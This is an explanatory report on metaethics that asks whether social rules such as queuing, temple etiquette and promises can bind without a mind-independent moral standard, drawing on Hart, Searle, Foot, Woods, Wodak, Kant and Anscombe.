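# Whether socially endorsed rules can bind without a mind-independent moral standard

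## The question and the main positions

A social rule, such as a tax law or a rule of table manners, exists because a group accepts it. Philosophers have long asked whether such rules can create real obligations and, if so, whether those obligations depend on a moral standard that no group created. These questions belong to metaethics, the branch of moral philosophy that studies what moral claims are about and what, if anything, makes them true.

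Each of these rules is in force in many places: queue for the bus, take off your shoes in the temple, do not torture. That means people there accept the rule and use it to guide their own conduct and criticise other people's. Suppose everybody stopped accepting all three.

The rule about queuing for the bus would no longer exist. A man who walked to the front of the crowd would not be jumping a queue, because there would be no queue. A woman who had waited an hour in the rain might still have a complaint against him, but she would have to appeal to fairness or need rather than to a rule of queuing.

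Much the same seems true of the temple. Wearing shoes inside insults the worshippers only because they take it as an insult. If nobody did, a visitor who kept his boots on would show no disrespect. A believer may object that the god of the temple would still mind. On that view the rule still holds, but it comes from the god instead of the worshippers. This raises Socrates' question in Plato's *Euthyphro* of whether the gods love pious acts because the acts are pious, or the acts are pious because the gods love them.

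Torture looks different. If nobody accepted the ban on it, the victim would suffer just as much. Many people would add that the torturer would do just as much wrong, and that people in such a world would be making a terrible mistake. Others hold that wrongness, like the rule about the bus, comes from what people accept, or perhaps from what they would accept if they thought about it properly.

A binding rule gives the people it addresses a real reason to comply, beyond the fact that the rule demands it. In chess, to use an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normativity in Metaethics*, there is a reason to castle early, but a person with no interest in chess can ignore it. Whether the ban on torture holds regardless of what anyone accepts is a separate question from whether it holds regardless of the consequences.

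### What "mind-independent" means

A diamond would consist of carbon even if everyone believed otherwise, but its monetary value would change if everyone came to value it differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* uses this example to distinguish facts that depend on minds from facts that do not, then notes that the distinction is hard to define precisely. Cars, for example, exist because creatures with minds designed them, yet a parked car goes on existing when nobody is thinking about it.

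The problem is worse in ethics, because nearly every moral theory makes right and wrong depend on minds in some way. Torture is wrong largely because it hurts, and pain is a state of mind. An injury often counts as an assault rather than an accident because someone intended it, and intention is a state of mind too. If any dependence on minds made morality mind-dependent, hardly anyone would count as believing in a mind-independent morality, including the philosophers who defend it.

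Milo (1995), in *Contractarian Constructivism*, distinguishes weak from strong mind-dependence. Moral facts are weakly mind-dependent if mental states are among their ingredients. Hedonistic utilitarianism, the theory that an act is wrong if it fails to produce the greatest available balance of pleasure over pain, makes every moral fact weakly mind-dependent. Moral facts are strongly mind-dependent if they hold only because somebody has, or would have under ideal conditions, an attitude towards the other facts. Two utilitarians may condemn the same acts, though one holds that failing to maximise pleasure simply is wrong and the other that it is wrong because an ideal observer would disapprove of it. Only the second view makes wrongness strongly mind-dependent.

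Milo calls facts that are free of the strong kind of dependence "stance-independent", and other philosophers use the term in much the same way. In *Moral Stance-Independence*, Cuneo counts a fact as stance-independent, roughly, if one can give a full metaphysical account of it without mentioning any attitude or attitude-like activity, actual or counterfactual.

Torture is still an awkward case. A person under torture feels pain but also wants it to stop, and wanting is an attitude. If torture is wrong partly because its victims want so badly for it to stop, its wrongness may depend on an attitude to torture. Elizabeth Tropman's formula handles such cases with the word "only". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, a moral fact about an act is objective if it does not depend *only* on some actual or hypothetical agent's attitudes to the act, or on that agent's beliefs or attitudes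 about its having the moral quality in question. Utilitarianism passes this test because, on that theory, the way the act compares with the alternatives matters as well as happiness.

Morton (2021), in *Normative principles and the nature of mind-dependence*, takes a different approach that better suits the present question. Morton argues that whether a moral fact is mind-dependent turns on the principle connecting mental states to the moral verdict, and that the usual ways of sorting moral facts, by the kind of mental state behind them or by whose it is, fail. For example, the principle that it is wrong to cause people agony for fun involves two mental states, agony and fun. The wrongness is mind-dependent only if the principle is true because somebody accepts it or would accept it. Otherwise it is mind-independent, however many mental states the principle involves. Utilitarianism as such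 is compatible with either view, because it ties wrongness to lost happiness without specifying what makes that connection hold.

From here on, this report follows Morton's lead in using *mind-independent standard* to mean a moral standard whose truth does not depend on anyone's attitudes to it, actual or ideal. The victim's wish for the pain to stop is an attitude to what is happening to her, not to the standard, so it does not make the standard mind-dependent.

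The same test applies to the bus queue. All sides agree that if I ought to queue, this is partly because other people accept the rule. They disagree about the principle, if there is one, that turns their acceptance into my obligation. Suppose the principle is that people should do their part in fair arrangements that benefit them. Those who think this principle is true regardless of what anyone thinks of it believe that the obligation to queue rests on a mind-independent standard, while those who think the principle itself holds only because people accept it do not.

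Someone might hold an intermediate position: everyone ought to do whatever their society accepts, and this principle is true whether or not any society accepts it. Particular obligations would then change with social opinion, but the standard behind them would not. Morton considers a similar theological position, which Gideon Rosen raised as an objection: acts are pious because the gods love them, and nothing further makes that principle true. This sounds like a clear case of mind-dependence, and Morton has to work to explain why the test classifies it as mind-independent. On the definition above, "do whatever your society accepts" would also be a mind-independent standard, though one with unusual content, because society did not create it.

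In the definition, "depend" concerns what explains what. If every fully informed and impartial person would condemn torture, their condemnation and its wrongness would always go together. That would not settle whether torture is wrong because they would condemn it or whether they would condemn it because it is wrong. Socrates asked the same question about the gods. *Mind independence versus mind nongroundedness* (2021) draws a related distinction between moral standards that no mind grounds and moral standards that hold independently of any mind. The definition here concerns grounding.

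Some authors use "mind-independence" in a weaker sense. Warenski, in *Defending Moral Mind-Independence*, takes it to be a central feature of ordinary moral thought that judging something to be wrong does not make it wrong. Almost everyone in the debate accepts this, including people who think that the judgments of ideal observers settle what is wrong, since an actual person can misjudge what an ideal observer would say. Milo likewise notes that moral truths can go beyond our evidence without being stance-independent. For example, the social order that ideally rational people would choose might prohibit capital punishment even though nobody has yet given a convincing argument that it would.

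It is uncertain whether the stronger distinction can support the arguments that philosophers base on it. Rosen surveyed attempts to state what is at issue and concluded in 1994 that "there is ultimately nothing in the neighborhood to discuss". Morton's proposal is partly a reply to such doubts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on normativity sets out a version of the same proposal and adds that the puzzles need more work. The distinction is still clear enough to separate three answers to the question of what makes a rule binding.

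### Three answers

Some philosophers think that *actual endorsement*, meaning acceptance by real people or institutions, is enough to make a rule bind. Cultural relativists hold a view of this kind about morality as a whole. Milo reads Gilbert Harman as holding one too, on which what is right for the members of a group depends on the conventions they intend to follow. Conventionalism is a related but narrower view, that social rules can oblige people because they are in force. Extreme conventionalists think that they always do. Someone can be a conventionalist about the rules for queues and temples without thinking that the ban on torture works in the same way.

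Others require *ideal endorsement*, the acceptance people would give under stated conditions, such as full information or impartiality. On this view a society can be wrong about its own rules, because what it accepts may differ from what it would accept under those conditions. Supporters disagree about whose acceptance counts. Roderick Firth appealed to an ideal observer who knows everything and has no personal stake. Milo appeals to a group of rational people choosing the terms of their life together. Richard Brandt asked which moral code each individual, if fully informed and rational, would want for the society she expected to live in. The answer can differ from person to person.

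Many who give this second kind of answer are constructivists, who hold that what agents would accept from a specified practical standpoint determines which moral claims are true. Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian, starts from what any rational agent must accept to act at all. Sharon Street starts from the values a particular agent already has and asks what follows from them.

The remaining answer is that the most basic moral standards need no endorsement, actual or ideal. Russ Shafer-Landau, David Enoch and Derek Parfit defend this answer and hold that moral facts lie outside the reach of natural science. Richard Boyd and David Brink also defend it, but think that moral facts are natural facts. Both camps can accept that social rules affect what we ought to do. They can agree, for example, that I ought to queue, that I would have no such obligation if nobody queued, and that a different society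 might oblige me to do something else. They add that some standard which nobody's acceptance created explains why the local practice binds me.

A philosopher can combine these answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) describes T. M. Scanlon as a realist about reasons and a constructivist about moral judgments.

The three answers also don't correspond neatly to positions on moral relativism, the view that moral claims are true or false only relative to the standards of a group or a person. To show that a relativist can believe in mind-independent moral facts, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of someone who believes that different duties apply to different castes and that this is simply how the universe is. Conversely, Firth's observer would give one verdict for everyone, although that verdict depends entirely on an attitude.

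Two more positions fall outside this dispute because they deny that any moral claim correctly describes a fact. Error theorists hold that people who make moral claims are trying to state facts, but that all such claims are false. Expressivists hold that moral claims express attitudes, such as disapproval, rather than describe anything.

### Who counts as a realist

Philosophers who agree about all of this can still disagree about what "realism" means. On a modest definition, a moral realist thinks that moral claims purport to report facts and that some of them are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005, revised July 2026) treats this as common ground among realists, and notes that some accounts also require the facts to be independent of human thought and practice. A cultural relativist who thinks that moral claims report facts about what societies accept, and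 that some of these reports are accurate, is a realist on the modest definition but not on the stricter one.

Philosophers disagree about whether constructivism is a form of moral realism. Korsgaard calls her view "procedural realism", on which moral questions have answers because there are correct procedures for reaching them. She contrasts it with "substantive realism", on which the procedures are correct because they track moral truths that were there already. David Copp and Mark LeBar interpret constructivism as realist, James Lenman interprets it as antirealist, and Street classes her own version as antirealist. Milo allowed that his theory might count as a weak form of realism but thought the label could mislead, since the moral facts in his theory do not exist apart from the choices of his imaginary contractors.

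Parfit, Shafer-Landau and Enoch are less accommodating. They think that making moral facts depend on us in any fundamental way changes the subject. *Response-Dependent Realism*, by contrast, argues that the gap is smaller than it looks, and that theories which tie moral facts to our responses have considerable resources for meeting the stricter definition. Julian (2017), who rejects mind-independence, avoids the term "moral realism", arguing that it wrongly suggests morality could be real only if it were independent of what we think about it.

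That complaint is fair, but the word is too common to avoid. From here on, "moral realism" means the view that moral truths exist and are mind-independent in the sense defined above. Korsgaard therefore counts as a constructivist and not a realist, regardless of how she describes herself.

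## When a rule is in force, and whether that gives a reason to obey it

People at a bus stop stand in line, and most of them look at their phones while they wait. A visitor could predict both habits, but only queuing is a rule. Nobody minds if a man reads a newspaper instead, but if he walks to the front, somebody will object and the others will think the objection fair.

H. L. A. Hart, a British legal philosopher, gave the best-known account of this difference in *The Concept of Law* (1961). In his account, a group has a social rule when its members mostly behave in a certain way and treat that behaviour as a standard for all of them. They criticise people who deviate, sometimes including themselves, press for conformity, and accept that both are justified. Hart called this outlook a "critical reflective attitude" (quoted in Waluchow, *Lessons from Hart*). An observer can record how often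 people queue and how often they scold queue-jumpers without sharing this attitude. Hart called the observer's position the external point of view. People who accept the rule and guide their own conduct by it take the internal point of view.

Hart's chapter *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules* describes a gunman who demands a man's money. The victim is *obliged* to hand it over, because the gunman will otherwise shoot him, but nobody would say that he *has an obligation* to. Saying that he was obliged mainly reports his beliefs and motives. Saying that someone has an obligation applies a rule to his case, and it can be true even if he fears nothing. For example, a conscript who has bribed the police and the court still has an obligation to report for service.

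Hart rejected the theory that having an obligation just means being likely to suffer for disobedience. Members of a group do expect trouble for anyone who breaks its rules, but they also think that the breach justifies the trouble, and the theory leaves out this belief.

Hart thought that only some social rules impose obligations. People say "you ought to take your hat off", but he thought it misleading to call this a duty. In his view, we keep the word "duty" for rules that people back with serious pressure, that they think necessary to social life or some prized part of it, and that may require them to give up something they want.

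Hart's account describes what people do and think, and Ronald Dworkin argued in *Social Rules and Legal Theory* (1972) that this could not explain duties. As Waluchow reports the objection, someone who finds a practice silly or insulting says that he has no duty to follow it, whatever others think, rather than that he has a duty which he rejects. A practice can help to justify a claim about what people ought to do, for example because others have come to rely on it, but Dworkin denied that the practice itself amounts to a duty. Waluchow defends Hart by distinguishing between two kinds of speaker. A historian who says that a society had a certain duty is right if its members behaved and thought in the required way, while a member who says the same thing to another member is usually applying a rule that she accepts.

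A claim of duty does not always depend on an existing practice. Vegetarians can claim that everybody has a duty not to eat meat, even where nearly everybody eats it. In a postscript, Hart conceded that his account fits only conventional rules, those that people support partly because others generally accept them. Queuing rules are conventional in this sense, but few people think that torture is wrong partly because everybody else thinks so.

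### Accepting a rule and going along with it

Later philosophers have disagreed about how much of Hart's account to keep. Laura Valentini's 2023 version focuses on people's attitudes. Roughly, a social rule exists when people publicly and widely accept a general rule, where accepting it means believing in its content and being committed to acting on it. Perry (2012) also argues for replacing Hart's theory with an "acceptance theory" in *Rules, Reasons, and Acceptance*.

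Nearly everyone in an office might privately think the rule about wearing ties is ridiculous, but still wear ties, compliment one another's, and raise an eyebrow at a man without one. Acceptance theories imply that the office has no social rule about ties, because most people there don't accept it. Lawless (2025), in *Against acceptance theories of social norms*, argues that this distinction is arbitrary. Defenders of acceptance theories can admit that such a rule shapes people's lives while denying that it is a social norm. But we talk about social norms to explain what people do or should do, and Lawless argues that general acceptance does not pick out a group of rules that deserves separate attention for either purpose. Lawless proposes instead that a rule counts as a social norm if people cooperate with practices that represent it as valid, whether or not they accept it.

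In *What Are Social Norms?*, Spiekermann and Dietrich (2025) hold that people make a rule by communicating, often without words, much as they make a law by voting and a contract by signing. They too move away from explaining rules by attitudes.

The dispute is partly about a word, but it matters to anyone who thinks that actual endorsement makes rules bind, because they have to say whether the office workers endorse the rule about ties. If going along with a rule counts as endorsing it, people can bind one another by rules that none of them believes in. If it doesn't, some of the rules people follow most faithfully do not bind them.

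### Searle's promise

Philosophers usually read David Hume as holding that no set of purely factual statements entails a statement about what anyone ought to do. If so, no description of a practice, however complete, could by itself establish that people ought to follow it. John Searle (1964), in *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"*, offered a promise as a counterexample. In slightly simplified form the argument has five lines:

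1. Jones said to Smith, "I hereby promise to pay you five dollars."
2. So Jones promised to pay Smith five dollars.
3. So Jones took on an obligation to pay.
4. So Jones has an obligation to pay.
5. So Jones ought to pay.

Searle gets from line 1 to line 2 by adding two non-moral facts, one about English and one about the occasion. Anyone who says those words under certain conditions makes a promise, and the conditions held. Smith was present, both men were conscious and spoke English, and Jones meant what he said and was not drugged, hypnotised, acting in a play or telling a joke.

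Searle thinks line 3 follows from what a promise is. A man who promises to pay commits himself in a way that a man who merely announces his intention to pay does not. Line 4 follows because someone who takes on an obligation then has it, unless something releases him. Line 5 follows because people ought to meet their obligations, unless something interferes.

Those "unless" clauses seem to let a moral judgment into the argument, since somebody may have to judge whether anything interferes. Searle replies that often there is no reason to the contrary, and so nothing to judge. If a critic still objects, the clause can move into the conclusion, which becomes "other things being equal, Jones ought to pay". That is still an "ought", and it does not depend on whether Jones wants to keep Smith's friendship.

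One might object that the argument relies on an unstated moral principle, that people ought to keep their promises. Searle thinks this principle is as empty as "triangles have three sides", because anyone who recognises something as a promise already grants that, other things being equal, its maker ought to keep it. He thinks philosophers overlook this partly because they confuse whether people ought to keep their promises, a question asked inside the institution of promising, with whether we ought to have that institution.

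Mackie (1977), in *Ethics*, replied that the conclusion holds only for someone who speaks within the institution of promising. An outsider who follows every step can conclude only that, by the rules of promising, Jones ought to pay. That is a fact about the rules, like the fact that a bishop in chess may move only diagonally. To say without qualification that Jones ought to pay, a speaker has to adopt those rules as her own, and neither what Jones said nor what English words mean requires her to do that.

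Searle had considered a similar reply. An anthropologist who studied the Anglo-Saxons could go through the whole derivation and mean only that, according to them, Jones ought to pay. Searle answered that this detached version does not refute the original, which is valid if we take its words literally. But the literal version has to use "promise" in the same sense throughout. If a promise is whatever counts as binding under the rules of promising, then Jones certainly made one, but line 5 means only that he ought to pay according to those rules. If a promise is an act that really gives its maker a reason to keep it, then line 5 follows, but a fact about English is not enough to establish that Jones made one.

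In *How to Get a Norm from a Speech Act*, Langton (2015) compares Jones's promise with a master's order to a slave. Each can create a new "ought", given conditions such as the master's authority. Langton concludes that speech acts can produce bad norms as well as good ones. By the rules of a slave society, the slave ought to obey, but hardly anyone today would infer that he has a reason to obey beyond fear of the consequences.

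A *formal requirement* is what a set of rules demands, whether or not anyone has reason to comply. An *authoritative requirement* is binding, meaning that people have a real reason to meet it. Jones and the slave both face formal requirements, but Searle needs Jones's to be authoritative too. In a later article, *Status functions and institutional facts*, Searle claimed that the rights and duties created by institutions in general give people reasons for action that do not depend on their desires. If that claim has no exceptions, it would also apply to the master's powers.

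### Foot's club secretary

Searle's unconditional "ought" is an example of what Immanuel Kant called a categorical imperative, which applies to a person regardless of what she wants. A hypothetical imperative, by contrast, prescribes an action as a means to something she wants or might want. Even philosophers who reject most of Kant's ethics have tended to agree that moral judgments are categorical. Philippa Foot disputed this in *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972).

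Foot's hypothetical imperatives cover passing wishes, long projects and self-interest. A man who wants hot coffee should warm the jug. A woman who wants to be a respectable philosopher should get up and do some work, even on mornings when she does not care about philosophy. If we advise a traveller to take a certain train because we think he is going home, we take the advice back when we learn that he is going somewhere else. But we do not take back a moral judgment when we learn that someone has different aims or interests. A cheat cannot refute the claim that he should not cheat by showing that cheating suits him.

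So far Kant seems to be right, but Foot noticed that judgments about much less serious matters work in the same way. Etiquette once required people to answer a third-person invitation in the third person, even if they thought the rule was nonsense. Or suppose a club secretary tells a member that he should not bring ladies into the smoking room. The member is resigning tomorrow and does not care what anyone in the club thinks of him. The secretary does not reply, "Sorry, I was mistaken," because the club's rule supports the "should" and the member's indifference does not change the rule.

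The argument can be set out in steps:

1. If "categorical" means only that a speaker need not withdraw the "should" when the other person does not care, then the rules of etiquette and of clubs are categorical.
2. Defenders of Kant's distinction deny that they are, because a person may reasonably ask why he should bother with etiquette.
3. So when they call morality categorical they must mean something more, namely that moral considerations by themselves give everyone a reason to act.
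4. Nobody has shown that moral considerations do this.
5. So nobody has shown that moral judgments have a better claim to be categorical than judgments of etiquette.

Foot devoted most of her argument to the fourth step. She wrote that a man who ignores morality "can be convicted of villainy but not of inconsistency". He would be inconsistent only if he had accepted morality's rules, and he may never have done so. He need not be irrational either. Foot took irrational actions to be those that somehow defeat the agent's own purposes, and a successful scoundrel's actions need not do that.

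People also say that morality is inescapable, or that we simply have to do what it requires. Etiquette is inescapable too, in the sense that an act can be rude even if the person doing it doesn't care about etiquette. A person may "have to" do something because others force him, or because he faces a penalty, as when someone with a bad cold has to stay in bed. A nurse has to make her rounds because she has accepted a role, which she could give up. Kant's followers mean none of these things when they say we have to be moral. Foot suspected that they were reporting a feeling produced by strict moral teaching, and that a person could feel bound in this way without being bound, just as he can feel as if he is falling without moving downward.

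Foot thought that people could still have reasons to be moral. Someone who cares about the suffering of others has a reason to help them, and his motive is unselfish because he wants their good, not a reputation for charity. If he did not care, Foot would still say that he ought to help, just as a club secretary can tell a departing member what he "should" do. But she denied that this "ought" would give him a reason, and thought that people who expected it to were trying to give the word "a magic force".

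The weak point in Foot's argument is her assumption that people have reason to do only what serves their interests or desires. If she is right, morality cannot give a reason to someone whose interests and desires it does not serve. But a Kantian such as Korsgaard, who tries to derive duties from agency itself, has no reason to accept the assumption.

Foot later gave up the assumption. In *Natural Goodness* (2001), influenced by the philosopher Warren Quinn, she argued that we cannot first settle what it is to act rationally and then ask whether morality meets that standard, because recognising other people's claims is part of reasoning well about what to do. She based this on the kind of animal a human being is. A wolf that eats with the pack but takes no part in the hunt is defective as a wolf, and a person who sees no reason to keep a promise has a comparable defect. On this view she would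 reject the fourth step of the argument. It is harder to see how the view would give anyone a reason to follow the rule about third-person invitations, since human beings live perfectly well without it.

### Schmetiquette

Comparing morality with etiquette can also raise our opinion of etiquette. In *The Authority of Formality*, Woods (2018) invents *schmetiquette*, a code that covers the same ground as etiquette but gives slightly different verdicts. A dinner guest can follow it or break it, so it does set a standard of correctness, but nobody cares about it. If someone accuses the guest of breaking it, he can ask what schmetiquette has to do with him, and that is a complete defence. Asking the same about etiquette is not a complete defence to a charge of rudeness, even when he had good reason to be rude.

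Woods therefore distinguishes three types of standard. *Mere standards of correctness*, such as schmetiquette, do not matter to us. *Formal standards*, among which Woods counts etiquette, the law and the rules of pool, do matter to us, but they do not give us reasons entirely by themselves. A *substantive standard* would, so if morality is substantive, the fact that it forbids an act is enough to explain why we have a reason not to do it. Woods complains that philosophers who care only about substantive standards lump etiquette together with schmetiquette and so miss an obvious difference between them.

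The difference is that etiquette is in force, which Woods explains using Hart's internal point of view. A standard is in force for a group when its members treat people who violate it as liable to criticism or punishment and take that liability seriously. Someone can be liable to criticism without deserving it. Woods thinks that a witness who lies in court to put away an obviously guilty and horrible criminal may do what she has most reason to do. If the court then punishes her for perjury, she cannot object that she broke no law. Woods says the same of Rosa Parks, who broke the rules of racial segregation on a bus. Those rules were presumably in force, so she was liable to criticism, but she had overwhelming reason to break them, and criticising her would have been seriously immoral.

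A group that takes etiquette seriously wants to avoid being called rude. If wanting something gives one some reason to pursue it, the group has some reason to respect etiquette, and so to do the particular things it requires. Woods calls the reason to respect the standard a *respect-based reason*. A philosopher who thinks that reasons come from values rather than wants could say instead that belonging to the group makes obedience valuable.

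The argument better supports the claim that "we" have a reason to obey a rule than the claim that each of us does. Woods admits that an individual may not share the group's attitude, and says that an individual has a reason of her own only if she stands in the right relation to the group's acceptance of the rule. Which relation is the right one depends on a general theory of reasons, which Woods leaves open. So a rule's being in force does not by itself give an individual a reason to obey it. Some further principle is needed, such as that people have reason to pursue what they want, and nothing in the argument suggests that the group created that principle by accepting it.

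A visitor to a temple seems to have more reason to take off his shoes than a wish to avoid criticism. If he keeps them on, he might appropriately feel guilty, as Testini (2025) notes, and other people might blame him. His reason seems to have more to do with the worshippers than with his own reputation.

### Etiquette as a kind of fiction

Other rules in force look much less respectable. *Mere formalities* (Wodak 2018) describes a real pimp called Kevin who lived by what he called the rules of the game. When Lois, a prostitute he liked and respected, disobeyed him, he beat her with a pool stick until it broke. Kevin knew this was immoral, but he thought he had to do it because the rules required it.

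Sceptics about authority say there are many standards, each with its own "ought", and that none has authority over the others. On their view, Kevin made a mistake by the standard of morality, and he would have made one by the standard of pimps if he had let the matter go. They cannot say that he followed the wrong standard. Wodak finds this deeply unattractive, as most people will.

Philosophers usually try to answer the sceptics by looking for what must be added to a mere rule to give it authority. Wodak suggests starting with real reasons instead. We understand fake ducks as imitations of real ones, and reasons of etiquette may likewise be imitations of real reasons. Etiquette would then be "not really normative" in roughly the way that Sherlock Holmes is not really a detective.

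To illustrate this, Wodak imagines children who pretend that tree stumps are bears. They run from the stumps, tie ropes around them and announce that everyone must capture bears. They act on this rule, yet they may also say that nobody *really* has to. An adult who says that the fork must go on the left, but that nobody really has to put it there, may likewise accept the rule without believing it. This view would also explain why fictional reasons lose to real ones when we decide what to do. If a host asks for a heavy turkey, a drawing of a one-ton turkey will not help, because the drawn turkey has no real weight.

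Wodak intends this to show only that some standards could have authority over others. It leaves open whether moral reasons are the real ones, and whether every standard like etiquette is a fiction. Wodak also concedes that the theory is surprising. People who read Harry Potter know they are dealing with make-believe, but people who lay a table do not seem to think they are. The theory also fits the temple case badly, because a visitor who takes off his shoes to avoid offending the worshippers need not be pretending anything.

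### Whether "authoritative" means anything extra

*Robust vs Formal Normativity II* (Howard and Laskowski 2023) argues that the search for a special kind of authority is a mistake. It is wrong to move a pawn three spaces in chess and wrong to drive drunk, but only drunk driving is serious. Some philosophers explain the difference by saying that the reasons against drunk driving have authority and the reasons of chess lack it. Howard and Laskowski explain it by the fact that drunk driving kills people. Once we know that, they argue, calling the danger to life an *authoritative* reason tells us nothing more. Someone who still wants to know where the authority is resembles the tourist in Gilbert Ryle's example, who has seen all the colleges and asks where Oxford University is.

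Their opponents point to conflicts, such as when morality requires you to stay and help but prudence favors taking the money and running. If morality and prudence are separate points of view, it may seem that only a higher point of view, with authority over both, could settle what to do. Howard and Laskowski deny that we need one. They think that moral and prudential reasons belong to a single set, and that we decide by weighing them all. Reasons of etiquette belong to the same set but usually weigh much less.

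Many people feel that morality and etiquette differ in kind as well as in weight, because we can ignore etiquette in a way that we cannot ignore morality. Howard and Laskowski reply that some reasons apply to everyone and others only to certain people. In their example, the Mafia's code, the omertà, gives reasons only to mafiosi who accept it, so the rest of us can ignore it when deciding what to do. When the code requires a mafioso to commit violence or extortion, the reasons it gives him tend to be weak, and the moral reasons against doing so outweigh them.

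This seems to commit them to saying that Kevin had some reason to beat Lois, though a very poor one. Wodak finds it implausible that such rules must give even a weak reason to obey.

Even if Howard and Laskowski are right, the distinction between formal and authoritative requirements survives in the modest sense given earlier, because it needs only real reasons, not a special kind of reason. They accept "because it hurts", "because you said you wouldn't" and "because it's rude" as answers to "Why shouldn't I do it?" Pain hardly needs further support as a reason. Rudeness might, if a guest who slurps his soup asks why he should care about being rude. His host could tell him that the noise disgusts the people sitting next to him. In a place where nobody minded the noise, the host would need a different reason.

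## Obligations said to hold regardless of endorsement or consequences

People who call moral duties "unconditional" often don't say which conditions they mean. They may mean that a duty applies whatever a person wants, whatever her society accepts, or whatever happens if she obeys. A duty can be unconditional in one of these senses without being unconditional in the others.

Foot's advice to warm the jug depends on wanting hot coffee but not on what society accepts, because a cold jug cools coffee everywhere. Her rule about third-person invitations applies whatever the guest wants, but it would disappear if people stopped accepting it.

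The rule about invitations also applies regardless of the results. A reply in the first person breaches etiquette even if it cheers up a lonely host. This is unremarkable, because formal requirements often apply regardless of results. A bishop in chess may move only diagonally even if a straight move would save a life, though a player in that position should obviously break the rule. It is harder to find a rule that applies regardless of results and still gives people a real reason to obey when the results are bad.

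Utilitarian duties depend on an action's results, not on whether a society accepts the duty. *Two Concepts of Rules* (Rawls, 1955) notes that for the English philosopher G. E. Moore, "I am morally bound to perform this action" means that the action will produce the greatest possible amount of good in the universe. Henry Sidgwick, a utilitarian of the previous generation, also made duty depend on results. What a society accepts can affect which action does the most good, but on these theories it does not create the duty to do the most good.

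Kant's duty not to lie does not depend on endorsement or consequences. He contrasted "I ought not to lie if I want to keep my reputation" with "I ought not to lie even if it brought me no disgrace", and by the 1790s he thought the second "ought" held whatever the results.

| Requirement | Holds whatever the agent wants? | Holds whatever society accepts? | Holds whatever the results? |
|---|---|---|---|
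| Warm the jug | No | Yes | No |
| Answer a third-person invitation in the third person | Yes | No | Yes, as a formal requirement |
| Do whatever produces the most good | Yes | Yes | No |
| Do not lie (Kant) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A duty can hold regardless of endorsement or consequences without being mind-independent. Kant's duty not to lie would hold even in a society that endorsed lying, but he also thought that it must be self-imposed to have any moral authority, as Timmermann (2025) explains in the *Introduction* to a book on Kant and lying. Constructivists who follow Kant ground the duty in what a rational will must accept, so it depends on an attitude, though not one that any actual society has to share.

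### The murderer and the householder

In 1797 the political writer Benjamin Constant complained that a "German philosopher" thought it a crime to lie to a murderer who is chasing our friend and asks whether the friend is hiding in our house. Constant held that we owe the truth only to people who have a right to it, and that nobody has a right to a truth that injures others. Kant had not published the view Constant attributed to him, but he defended it in a reply the same year, *On a Supposed Right to Tell Lies from Benevolent Motives*.

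The householder cannot keep quiet, because Kant supposes that he has to answer yes or no. Timmermann's *Bidding farewell to Kant’s ‘murderer at the door’* (2025) explains that the murderer is threatening to kill the householder too. Kant does not ask him to volunteer his friend's hiding place, but if he is forced to answer, he must say what he believes to be true.

Kant argues that a truthful answer may harm the friend but does not wrong him, because the householder has no choice about telling the truth and the harm is therefore an accident. A lie wrongs mankind in general, because the liar does what he can to undermine trust in statements, and contracts depend on that trust. Kant adds that a lie may backfire. If the friend has slipped out unnoticed and the householder says the friend is out, the murderer may leave and meet him in the street, and the householder will then have to answer for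 his death.

The last argument is odd from someone who thinks results don't matter. It shows that a lie can have bad results, but here the truth seems much more likely to have them. The point about harm assumes what Kant needs to prove, since the householder lacks a choice only if truthfulness has no exceptions.

Kant's argument that lies undermine trust is weak if read as a prediction, because people would hardly give up on contracts after hearing that somebody had lied to a murderer. That reading would also make the duty not to lie depend on results. Kant seems to have meant something else, since he grants that the lie may wrong no particular person. He objects that the liar makes an exception to a principle that, in his view, stops being a principle once it has exceptions.

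A defender of the rule "never lie" must explain why it should not be "never lie except to save an innocent person from a murderer". Anscombe (1958), in *Modern Moral Philosophy*, objected that it never occurred to Kant that a lie could be relevantly described as anything other than a lie. A rule that ignores results must still describe the acts it covers, and a more detailed description may include those results.

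Some of Kant's admirers have tried to soften his position. Otfried Höffe points out that the essay concerns law and sets ethics aside, and Allen Wood thinks that Kant exaggerated to impress his audience. Timmermann replies that Kant was just as strict about lying in ethics, and that Wood's reading has Kant misrepresenting his own views to discourage lying. Timmermann nonetheless calls the argument about contracts "woefully inadequate philosophically". Mertens (2016), in *On Kant's Duty to Speak the Truth*, also thinks that Kant's position cannot be saved, but values the essay for what it reveals about his philosophy of law. On Mertens's reading, truthfulness is a strict legal duty for Kant because a society under law could not exist without it.

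In the 1770s, according to Timmermann, Kant thought that lying was wrong because it broke a tacit social contract that lets people exchange information, and he allowed untruthful statements in some extreme cases. By the 1790s he regarded truthfulness as a duty that speakers owe to themselves, and he no longer allowed exceptions. A duty based on agreement can also be exceptionless, because people who distrust one another's judgment about when to make exceptions could agree to a rule that allows none.

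### Framing one person to save five

Suppose a mob will kill five people unless the court hangs somebody for a notorious crime. The judge cannot find the criminal, but he can frame a man he knows to be innocent, and nobody will ever know. If only the number of deaths matters, the judge should frame him.

Many people who would lie to the murderer in Kant's example would refuse to frame an innocent man. The lie deprives the murderer of nothing he has a good claim to, whereas the frame-up kills someone who has done nothing wrong. So someone can think that consequences override the duty not to lie without thinking that they override the duty not to frame the innocent.

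Anscombe held that having a court punish a man for something he clearly did not do is unjust in itself, while other acts are unjust only in normal circumstances. Destroying a man's machine is usually unjust, but perhaps not if blowing it up is the only way to divert a flood. In her view, no circumstances could make it just to punish someone known to be innocent. She refused to argue with anyone who thought in advance that such an act might be an option, saying that such a person "shows a corrupt mind".

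When Anscombe read the paper aloud, someone raised the case of a government that must execute an innocent man or face a hydrogen bomb war. She objected that such examples assume only two possible courses, when perhaps the government could pretend to comply and arrange for the victim to "escape". That is good advice for a real government, but a philosopher can stipulate that the escape will fail, and we must then still decide whether the government may execute him.

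An *absolute duty* must be kept however bad the results. A judge with an absolute duty not to frame the innocent must refuse to do so even if a mob will then kill a million people. A *threshold duty* must be kept only until the results of keeping it would be bad enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) illustrates this with torture. If the threshold lies between two lives and a thousand, a person may not torture an innocent man to save two others, but may do so to save a thousand. Some philosophers think the threshold is the same for every duty, and others think it rises with the seriousness of the wrong.

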